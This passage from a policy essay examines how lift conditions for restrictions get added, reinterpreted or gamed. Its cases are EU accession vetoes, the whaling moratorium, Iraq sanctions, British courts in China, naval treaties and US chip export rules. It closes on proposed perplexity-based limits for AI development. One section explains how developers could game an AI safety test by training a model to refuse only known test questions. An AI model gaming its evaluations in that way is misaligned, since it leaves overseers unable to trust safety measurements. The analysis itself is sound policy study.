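The amendment is therefore defensible as a reading of the minority criterion, though Bulgaria applies that reading only to North Macedonia. The demands about history are much harder to defend. It is difficult to see how agreement on a medieval archbishopric would make North Macedonia a better member of the EU, and historians who disagree in good faith can never meet a condition that requires them to agree.

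### Conditions met, benefit withheld

Bulgaria has been on the other side of such a dispute. It and Romania joined the EU in 2007, but not the Schengen area, where people cross borders without checks. Their accession terms made entry depend on a technical evaluation of matters such as border control and police databases, followed by a unanimous decision by existing Schengen members.

| Case | Conditions found to be met | Benefit granted | Delay |
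|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria and Romania, Schengen air and sea borders | June 2011 | March 2024 | 12 years 9 months |
| Bulgaria and Romania, Schengen land borders | June 2011 | January 2025 | 13 years 6 months |
| Kosovo, visa-free travel | July 2018 | January 2024 | 5 years 5 months |

EU ministers recorded in June 2011 that Bulgaria and Romania had completed the Schengen evaluation, and the Commission supported their entry. The Netherlands and Finland then blocked it over corruption and weak courts. Corruption matters for border control because a guard who takes bribes at one frontier lets people into the whole area. But the EU was already monitoring both countries' courts under a separate procedure, and success in that procedure was not a condition for joining Schengen until the Netherlands and Finland added it.

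By the end of 2022 the Commission thought both countries had done enough under that procedure too. Austria then vetoed them over irregular migration, while the Netherlands still opposed Bulgaria. At the same meeting, Austria let in Croatia, which also lies on a major migration route. Austria had a real problem with asylum applications that year, but a rule about migration routes would have counted against Croatia as well. Austria eventually gave way, first on airports and seaports and then on land borders.

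In 2012 the European Commission gave Kosovo a list of 95 requirements for visa-free travel to the Schengen area. In 2016 it reported that Kosovo still had to ratify a border agreement with Montenegro and build a record of prosecuting serious corruption and organised crime. Kosovo ratified the agreement in March 2018, and in July the Commission confirmed that it had met every requirement. The European Parliament backed visa-free travel that year, but EU governments did not agree to it until December 2022. France and the Netherlands were among those with doubts, which concerned migration and crime.

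EU governments decide on visas by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single country could have blocked visa-free travel for Kosovo. Kosovo waited because too few governments were ready to vote yes, and governments didn't have to name a new condition to justify the wait. When they agreed, they linked the start of visa-free travel to a new EU system for screening travellers, but set 1 January 2024 as the latest start date. The screening system was late, so visa-free travel began on that date without it.

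### When the bar comes down

Thirteen countries joined the EU between 2004 and 2013 under the Copenhagen criteria, and members have sometimes relaxed a condition to admit a country. For example, the EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania before they had finished their court reforms and monitored the remaining work afterwards.

A veto can even make it easier for a country to join. EU leaders had hoped that Cyprus would settle its division before joining, but Greece threatened to block the whole 2004 enlargement if Cyprus was left out. Cyprus joined that year while still divided.

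In reversed conditionality, the applicant sets terms for the incumbents because it has something they badly want. Tittel-Mosser (2018) used the term for Morocco, whose help in controlling migration gave it bargaining power over the EU. Candidates for EU membership can get conditions diluted or postponed in the same way, especially when members fear losing a candidate to a rival power.

Russia's invasion gave Ukraine that sort of importance. Ukraine applied in February 2022 and became a candidate in under four months, whereas North Macedonia had waited 21 months. In November 2023 the Commission recommended opening talks, although Ukraine had completed only four of the seven reforms the Commission had asked for. Hungary later held up the opening of negotiating clusters, but Ukraine and Moldova have since opened those on fundamentals and external relations, according to PoliticsGeo's *Delivering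 on EU Enlargement*. The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) reports that the Commission's 2026 package proposes roadmaps to membership for Ukraine, Moldova, Albania and Montenegro.

Countries that join the EU faster may receive fewer benefits of membership. For Ukraine, the Commission has proposed arrangements that would "significantly limit" farm payments and market access for sensitive products. It also wants future accession treaties to let the EU suspend a new member's voting rights in cases of serious backsliding. This would let existing members admit a country sooner without giving up all control over it, but the power could become another means of pressure.

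EU members sometimes ease the conditions for accession as well as tighten them, but this doesn't mean they apply them fairly. Nowinowski reports that the Commission has rated Albania less ready for membership than North Macedonia. Yet after members separated the two countries' bids in 2024, Albania went on to open all six negotiating clusters. Members' interests explain the pace of accession better than candidates' preparation does, whether members speed it up or slow it down. If lifting a halt on AI depended on a vague safety condition, two governments that both wanted to resume could likewise declare it met before it was.

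### Proposals to cut the vetoes

Most reformers want to keep unanimity for the largest decisions and remove it from intermediate steps. Germany and Slovenia proposed in 2024 that a qualified majority should decide whether a candidate has met the opening benchmarks and may open a cluster. Subotić and Cvetanova calculate that this would reduce each member's veto points from 49 to 36. If each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using its veto at each point, as assumed earlier, a candidate's chance of finishing without a veto would rise from 27% to 38%.

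Others would go further. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, proposed keeping unanimity only for opening and closing accession talks, according to BTA's *EU Enlargement Commissioner Proposes that Only Decisions to Start and End Accession*. IEP Berlin's *A Europe that Acts* (2026) makes a similar proposal so that unrelated disputes do not block technical steps. Clingendael's *Unblocking decision making in EU enlargement* also recommends considering majority votes in the middle of the process. In October 2026 the Commission suggested majority votes for opening negotiating clusters and other intermediate steps.

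CER's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* notes that smaller members are the most reluctant because they fear losing influence. Subotić and Cvetanova suggest a compromise that would require the support of 72% of member states, or 20 of the 27, instead of the usual 15. This would stop one country from blocking a step alone, but it would not have helped Serbia, because eight members were opposed and only 19 would have voted in favour.

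Bruegel points out that the treaty clauses that allow a switch to majority voting don't apply to enlargement. Subotić and Cvetanova in effect argue that no such clause is needed, because the treaty requires unanimity only at the start and end of the process, and members can rewrite the negotiating frameworks themselves. Even if they are right, every member would have to agree to the rewrite, including those that now use the veto.

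Another idea is to withhold the veto only from new members. Anton Hofreiter, a German member of parliament, has argued that they might give it up for a time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement standoff*. This could reassure governments that worry about a larger EU, where the European Commission (2026) expects unanimity to be even harder to reach. Bruegel objects that it would punish new members for how existing members have behaved, and might permanently create two classes of membership.

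None of these changes would help North Macedonia much at present. The members unanimously wrote the constitutional amendment into the country's negotiating framework in 2022, so the amendment would remain a condition however they voted on the next step.

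## Three bans and controls that had stated exit conditions

Unlike a country that gives up on joining the EU, a country under a ban or sanctions can't carry on much as before, because the restriction stays until somebody ends it. The international ban on commercial whaling, the United Nations (UN) sanctions on Iraq and the British courts that once operated in China all came with written terms for reconsidering or ending them. No country was released from any of the three through a finding that it had met those terms.

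These disputes are well known because the exit conditions changed or the restrictions ended late, so they can show how this happens but not how often. Restrictions that end on time attract little attention. In March 1991, for example, the UN Security Council lifted its trade measures against Kuwait within days of the Iraqi army's expulsion, and hardly anyone has written about it since.

### The whaling moratorium

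The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets whaling rules for its member governments and keeps the binding ones in a document called the Schedule. In 1982 its members added paragraph 10(e), which set commercial catch limits at zero for all stocks from the 1985/86 season. According to the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the same paragraph committed members to keep the ban under review using "the best scientific advice". By 1990 "at the latest", they were to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

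Strictly speaking, this isn't a lift condition, because it gave the IWC a deadline for assessing and considering but didn't specify how many whales there must be before hunting could resume. Even so, some of the ban's supporters described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes the British delegation in 1981 as wanting "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Britain said it might consider lifting the ban if somebody showed beyond reasonable doubt that stocks could safely stand some hunting, and satisfactory killing methods were available. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist, is arguing for whaling, but Britain's words are on the record.

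The IWC as a whole is the certifier. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the members who vote. Opponents of whaling needed that majority to impose the ban, and supporters now need it to lift the ban. Suppose all 37 members at the 1982 meeting had voted and 28, the minimum, had backed the ban. To lift it later, 19 of those 28 would have to change sides. If only ten did, whaling would have a majority of 19 to 18, but the limits would stay at zero.

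In 2006, members declared by a majority of one that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". The ban continued because the declaration was an ordinary resolution, which needs only a simple majority and is not binding.

The 1990 deadline also passed without a change. The amendments from that July's meeting, listed in the International Whaling Commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990), updated the dates of whaling seasons but kept the catch limits at zero. In *Whither Whaling?* (1992), Gambell, who was the IWC's secretary, explained that the scientific work had taken longer than expected. He thought the Antarctic's 750,000 or so minke whales should be able to sustain modest catches.

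### The scientists finish their part

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent about eight years on a formula for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It banned hunting of any population below 54% of its natural size and set quotas that would let populations climb above 70%, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Morishita cites a leading fisheries scientist's view that almost every fishery in the world would have to close under the same rules.

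In 1992 the committee unanimously recommended a draft of the procedure, and the IWC accepted it. A year later the committee unanimously recommended the finished version, but the IWC did not adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned. In his resignation letter, which Morishita reprints, Hammond wrote that the IWC's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point was of having a committee if IWC members treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt".

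Hammond, who was not asking for whaling to resume, told The Independent that adopting the procedure would not commit the IWC to ending the moratorium, and that members would still have to debate humane killing and international observers. One reader's reply in the same paper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, objected that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right. That was a reasonable objection in 1993, but by the next year's meeting the IWC had considered a US fisheries service review of the procedure, and the Scientific Committee agreed that it had dealt with the concerns the review raised.

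In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted the procedure, which they called the "main scientific component" of a larger package, but reaffirmed that nobody should apply it until the whole package was in the Schedule. The missing parts included a system of inspection and observation, and a way to keep total catches within the limits.

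This scheme predates Hammond's resignation. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) traces its main elements to 1992, and Hammond's own letter refers to it. Morishita therefore has the timing wrong when he calls it a "new hurdle" that members set up after the resignation in order to stall. But the scheme was still an added condition compared with the 1982 text, which mentions science and stocks but not inspection.

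### Why inspection was a fair demand

A catch limit protects whales only if whalers keep to it, and Soviet whalers had not. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, a third, to the IWC. In the Antarctic, they killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

False reports also led the IWC to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported taking mostly males. Members concluded that whalers were hunting too many males, so they lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage catches of the smaller females, which were already more depleted than the males.

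The Soviet Union opposed international observers for many years. Ivashchenko and Clapham write that its large-scale illegal catches stopped when an observer scheme began in 1972, although some falsification continued. *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011) adds that Soviet inspectors had been present for most of the illegal hunting and mainly helped crews meet production targets. This record supports inspection, particularly by international inspectors.

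The full extent of the fraud came out only after the Cold War, and members cited it in their 1994 resolution. So the demand for inspection rested partly on new evidence and served the ban's stated purpose. Inspection was still needed alongside the catch-limit procedure, because the procedure wouldn't stop a fleet from exceeding its next quota, even though, as Morishita points out, it allows for large errors in records of past catches.

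### Ten years of negotiation over the scheme

Members never settled what the scheme should contain. A background note to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists the questions still open in 2001, including how many ships should carry international observers, how to track vessels, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay.

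By 2005 the chair's proposed package had nine parts. Besides inspection, it covered animal welfare, a voluntary code for scientific whaling and a provision initially limiting whaling to national waters. It also linked agreement on the scheme to the lifting of paragraph 10(e), which would have given the whaling countries a definite goal. Each part drew objections from at least some governments. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005), delegates decided to develop further options instead of seeking compromises, and ended up with more options for most of the package.

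One argument was over the "blue box", a Norwegian device that cost less than £8,500 per boat. It recorded a vessel's position and used sensors to detect when the crew fired a harpoon or hauled in a whale. Norway wanted it to replace the national inspector on every boat. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and Spain objected that it could not collect everything they wanted to know, such as how long each whale took to die. Time to death has no bearing on whether a fleet has exceeded its quota, but Britain had raised killing methods as early as 1979, so it did not invent the concern to block a nearly complete scheme.

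Britain also presented a paper proposing that catch limits last three years and then return to zero unless the IWC set new ones. Whaling countries would have needed a new three-quarters majority every three years.

The negotiations broke down that June, after more than ten years and more than 40 meetings. Morishita writes that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents proposed another. The opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and refusing to pay for enforcement. The working group's report partly supports both sides. It shows that demands multiplied, but also that Norway and Japan resisted some of the controls, including an IWC system for documenting whale products through the supply chain.

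In 1994 the IWC added a restriction that is hard to justify by the moratorium's purpose. It created a sanctuary around Antarctica where commercial whaling is illegal "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks, so even evidence that the stocks had recovered would not make whaling legal there. Outside experts commissioned by the Scientific Committee to review the sanctuary concluded in 2004 that it was "not ecologically justified", though they thought clear goals and a management plan could make it useful.

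### Japan leaves

Many members had come to oppose whaling at any level. In 1981 Britain acknowledged other countries' "legitimate commercial interest", but the UK Government's later policy paper, *The International Whaling Commission*, set out its opposition to all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples. *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes the dispute as a battle over values in which scientific advice carried little weight. Paragraph 10(e) contains no test of whether killing whales is wrong, however sincerely a government may believe that it is. A commentator in The Independent accepted that countries had every right to oppose whaling, but criticised them for using delaying tactics instead of openly stating their moral objection.

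Most governments also lose very little by opposing whaling. Morishita calls it a "no-cost position", popular with voters and campaigners, and most members have no whaling industry, so they have little reason to moderate their demands.

Three whaling countries got around the ban in different ways. Norway filed a formal objection, which the convention allows, and so was never bound by the ban. Iceland gave notice of withdrawal by 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation. Japan stayed a member and hunted under permits for scientific research.

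In 2010 the IWC's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year compromise. The ban would stay in the Schedule, members would accept some whaling, and the whaling countries would catch substantially fewer whales. Members couldn't agree on it. Morishita argues that the proposal would have saved whales, and that campaigners helped to defeat it by misrepresenting it as the end of the ban.

In 2018 IWC members rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling and adopted a non-binding declaration that envisages protecting whales permanently, according to The Jakarta Post's *Japan on brink of IWC pullout after commercial whaling comeback blocked* (2018). Australia's commissioner rejected Japan's complaint that the IWC was dysfunctional and intolerant. When Japan announced that it would leave, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited the IWC's failure to properly consider changing the moratorium,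 which paragraph 10(e) had required it to do by 1990.

The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan planned to start whaling in its own waters the next day, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). The moratorium stayed in place but no longer applied to Japan.

### Iraq and paragraph 22

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set terms for ending its trade embargo on Iraq. *Resolution 687* (1991) has one rule for Iraq's imports and another for its exports.

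| | Paragraph 21 | Paragraph 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Sales of goods to Iraq, apart from food, medicine and essential civilian supplies | Purchases of Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, and related payments |
| Test for relief | Iraq's "policies and practices", including whether it had carried out all relevant resolutions | Completion of the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13, and a compensation programme that the Council had approved |
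| Result of passing | The Council decides whether to reduce or lift the ban | The ban has "no further force or effect" |

Paragraph 22 looks like an unusually firm promise. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear-weapons material, and accept long-term monitoring. If it did, the oil ban would end, whatever else the Council thought of its government.

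But the ban would fall away only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had finished. Under the UN Charter, such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Even if the other fourteen members had been convinced that Iraq had disarmed, the United States could have kept the ban by voting no, without having to prove that any weapons remained. The ban also had no expiry date, so its supporters never needed a vote to continue it.

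American leaders said that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. In May 1991, less than seven weeks after the resolution, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with governments that would lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. She wanted Iraq to comply with every Council resolution, and doubted that it ever would under Saddam. That November, President Bill Clinton said sanctions would stay in place for as long as Saddam lasted.

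Bush's demand added a condition, because paragraphs 8 to 13 do not mention who governs Iraq. Albright's was closer to reinterpretation. She took the test in paragraph 21, compliance with all relevant resolutions, and applied it to the whole embargo, including oil. Council members had already argued about how to read the two paragraphs, as the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP 1995) described. Her reading also tied relief to a growing list of resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* counts 39 Council resolutions on the subject from 1992 to 2002, though many placed no new duty on Iraq.

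The governments on the other side had interests too. MERIP noted that Russia was using Iraq to reassert itself as a world power.

### What Iraq hid, and what it no longer had

The United States had good reason not to trust Iraq. In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. It did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995. It admitted to having filled weapons only after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

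Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, but the resolution required it to accept their destruction "under international supervision". With no inspectors watching and few reliable records, Iraq could not later prove what it had destroyed. An honest certifier could therefore have refused to find that Iraq had "completed all actions", even if few or no weapons were left.

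After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. In 2004 it reported finding only a few old chemical munitions and no stockpiles, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

American policy still weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate, just as doubts about membership weaken it for EU candidates. Saddam, who had to decide whether to comply, had been told that the reward would not come while he ruled. This can't explain all the concealment, because Iraq made its first false declaration a month before Bush spoke.

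In 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body. The suspension would lapse unless the Council renewed it, so a single veto could have brought the sanctions back. Iraq refused and did not readmit inspectors until November 2002.

The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May 2003, a month after Saddam's government fell, but kept the restrictions on arms. It did so without finding that Iraq had completed the steps in paragraphs 8 to 13. In practice, Iraq got relief because Saddam was out of power, which was the condition Bush had announced twelve years earlier.

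### British courts in China

From the 1840s, British people accused of crimes in China were tried by British consular officials and judges, not Chinese ones. This privilege, known as extraterritoriality, also covered civil claims against them, and other foreign powers had similar rights. In 1901, after foreign armies had occupied Beijing, China promised to renegotiate its commercial treaties. Its new treaty with Britain, signed in September 1902, was published as the UK Government's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and China respecting Commercial Relations* (1903).

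In Article XII, Britain agreed to help China reform its legal system. Britain would be "prepared to relinquish" its rights once it was "satisfied" that Chinese laws, the way China administered them, and "other considerations" justified doing so. Britain therefore decided when to give up its own privilege. "Other considerations" could mean almost anything, and under Article XVI the English text prevailed if it differed from the Chinese.

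The promise about courts is a single sentence with no date, review or panel, although the negotiators wrote precise terms on other matters. Article VIII, on abolishing Chinese taxes on goods in transit, has sixteen sections. It sets a target date of 1 January 1904 and caps the import surcharge that China could levy in exchange at one and a half times the ordinary duty. Complaints go to a panel of one Chinese official, one British officer and one customs officer, who decide by majority. Article XV allows either side to ask for a revision of the tariff every ten years.

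Another part of the treaty even widened British courts' influence. Chinese investors in British companies had to accept the companies' rules as British courts interpreted them, and Chinese courts had to enforce those interpretations.

China got a more detailed answer in 1926, when a commission on extraterritoriality met in Beijing with members from China and twelve foreign countries. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the powers had agreed to set it up. The commission found that China was not ready for extraterritoriality to end, because its laws were incomplete and military commanders interfered with the courts. It recommended a list of reforms and said that the powers could give up their rights once China had reasonably complied.

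These were real problems. Rival armies controlled much of China in 1926, and a foreigner on trial there had reason to worry that a local general would ignore the law. The list was also much better than "other considerations", because China now knew what to work on. But the foreign members represented governments that would lose a privilege if the members judged China ready, and the Chinese member signed the report only with a reservation.

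The treatment of Germans makes it doubtful that the quality of Chinese courts was decisive. China cancelled Germany's treaty rights when it declared war in 1917, and Germans remained under Chinese jurisdiction after Germany's defeat. In the 1920s, a German merchant and a British merchant in Shanghai therefore answered to different courts, although China's laws were the same for both.

China's Nationalist government announced that it would end extraterritoriality from 1930, but did not enforce the decision. British and Chinese negotiators had a draft agreement by June 1931 and shelved it after Japan invaded Manchuria that September. Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights in treaties signed on 11 January 1943. By then China was their ally against Japan, and Japanese troops held Shanghai and the other main ports where the foreign courts had sat, so the rights had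 little practical value. China had also adopted modern civil and criminal codes, which may have made the decision easier, but no new commission had found its courts satisfactory.

### What brought release

| | Whaling | Iraq | Foreign courts in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated terms | Assess stocks by 1990 and consider new limits | Complete listed disarmament steps | Satisfy Britain about Chinese law and "other considerations" |
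| Certifier | IWC members, by three-quarters of those voting | Security Council, with five vetoes | Britain |
| Main move | Added condition: the inspection scheme | Added condition: Saddam's removal; reinterpretation of paragraph 22 | None needed at first, because the terms were so vague; a list of reforms in 1926 |
| How release came | Japan left; the ban remained | Invasion and a change of government | Wartime alliance |

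Power mattered more than compliance in all three cases, but some applicants had better records than others. The whaling countries could cite a finished scientific procedure that the IWC's own experts unanimously supported. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years. China had made progress with its laws but could not stop soldiers from interfering in its courts.

Precise wording helped less than one might expect. Iraq's disarmament steps were far more specific than Britain's "other considerations", yet one permanent member could set them aside by refusing to agree that Iraq had completed them. The specific text still helped other governments see that Washington was asking for something the resolution did not contain. China could not show that Britain had departed from Article XII, because any refusal would have been consistent with its wording.

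How easily a state could leave also differed. Japan could withdraw from the whaling convention without losing its fleet, and other members had little to threaten it with. Iraq could not withdraw from a Security Council embargo. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt AI development, a state that left would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still face attack. Its position would so be much closer to Iraq's than to Japan's.

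## Measures that stop measuring: gaming and the case for changing the metric

Soviet whaling fleets evaded catch limits by lying about their catches. An applicant can also game a measure without lying, by improving its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A certifier that discovers this has a good reason to change the measure, but a certifier could also claim to have discovered it just to cause delay.

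### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four could occur under the hypothetical treaty that releases a developer once its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests.

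- **Regressional:** A high score is partly luck. If half the variation in scores comes from which requests the testers happened to pick, a model that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average.
- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests may well recognise danger better than one that refuses 60%, but a model that refuses 100% may simply refuse everything, including a doctor's questions.
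- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together only because something else causes both. Careful developers run more tests and so publish longer safety reports. If the treaty required 200 pages, careless developers would write 200 pages without running any more tests.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with other aims exploits the measure. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to refuse exactly those.

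Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves gaming, and the variants need different remedies. If a model may have passed by luck, the test can be repeated with fresh questions without changing the standard. If a model passes by refusing everything, the test needs a second measure, such as how often the model answers harmless questions, but that adds a condition even if it is sensible. A council that cites Goodhart's law should therefore have to say which problem it found.

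The adversarial variant also creates a dilemma. If the council publishes a test and promises never to change it, developers have years to learn how to pass without being safe, but if the council can change the test whenever it likes, it can fail anybody. Governments have come close to the first extreme with warships and to the second with computer chips.

### Warship tonnage

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a battleship race. They used a ship's weight as the measure of its fighting power. The treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because they would otherwise have had to give up a ton of guns or armour for every ton of oil.

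The treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each navy's total battleship tonnage. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. The race then moved from battleships to cruisers, and all five navies were soon building cruisers at or near the 10,000-ton limit, larger than most of those they already had.

Navies also designed ships around the treaty's definitions. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 to keep it outside the carrier allowance. The United States was converting two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, which the treaty limited to 33,000 tons each. It built them to about 36,000 by relying on a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. Italy exceeded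 the cruiser limit by more than 1,000 tons with each of its Zara-class ships.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 counted carriers of any size and capped the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan. Small carriers had gone uncounted for eight years, and closing that gap needed the agreement of Japan, which had exploited it. But the need for agreement also meant that no government could change the measure against another's will. Japan then built cruisers with smaller guns to meet the new limit, using mountings that could later take 8-inch guns, and fitted the larger guns after leaving the treaty system.

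### The chip rule that Nvidia designed around

The US Commerce Department could change its own measure without anyone else's approval. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

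Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had a product just over both thresholds, the A100. About a month later it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but the A800 was still very useful for that work.

In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth threshold, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

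| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | about 64 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,400, just under a lower threshold | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

Dropping the bandwidth threshold was justified. The A800 was new evidence that bandwidth was a poor guide to a chip's usefulness, and the change served the rule's purpose of slowing China's AI development. Commercial protection is an unlikely motive, because an American company lost sales as a result. But the new rule also caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia had not designed to get around the earlier rule. The argument for restricting it was that people can train AI models on gaming cards, which is separate from the argument about the A800.

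Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the line so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Such a threat deters gaming, but it also means sellers can't rely on the published thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed licences to sell the H20 to China. That August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue, although the chip hadn't changed.

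### OpenAI's common limits

AI developers are now arguing over a measure for limiting themselves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

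On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly draws on intelligence gained by learning to predict text. He also published OpenAI's losses, even though this helps competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, notes that the figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

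Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

This is a lift condition, and potentially a much clearer one than "broad scientific consensus", because it would pair a number with a specific technical achievement. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The successor to today's monitors also has no definition yet.

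There may be little time to settle either. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At the recent rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about eleven weeks later and 0.68 after four months. At the older rate, it would have taken almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty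 for violations. "Enough" safeguards is as open to reinterpretation as "acceptable" monitoring in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Tying the limits to human abilities adds a second variable, because somebody would have to judge how much those abilities had grown.

### The same text in more pieces

Loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. On the day of Pachocki's essay, David Manheim, co-author of the paper on Goodhart's law, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. That lowers its loss per token, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

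In an invented example, two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,050. The first model's developer splits the text into 1,250 tokens, for a loss of 0.84 per token. The second developer splits it into 1,750 tokens, for a loss of 0.60 per token. If both had to stay above a minimum of 0.70 per token, the rule would stop the second developer but let the first keep improving its model, even though the two models are equally good.

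Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by words instead of tokens gives both models in the example a loss of 1.05. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" also leaves room for such a correction. Davidmanheim still objected that a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. That seems harsh for a first proposal with no number in it. The objection would be serious if developers had already agreed on 0.70 per token, because any later correction would make the threshold easier or harder for someone to meet.

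Other differences are harder to remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores also vary with the data and training methods, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which its graph may not correct for. Anthropic has also published its losses, but the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's losses start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. If read on OpenAI's scale, that figure would put even the first Claude model far beyond the point where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

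### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic released its figures on 4 December with a reply from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's essay and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

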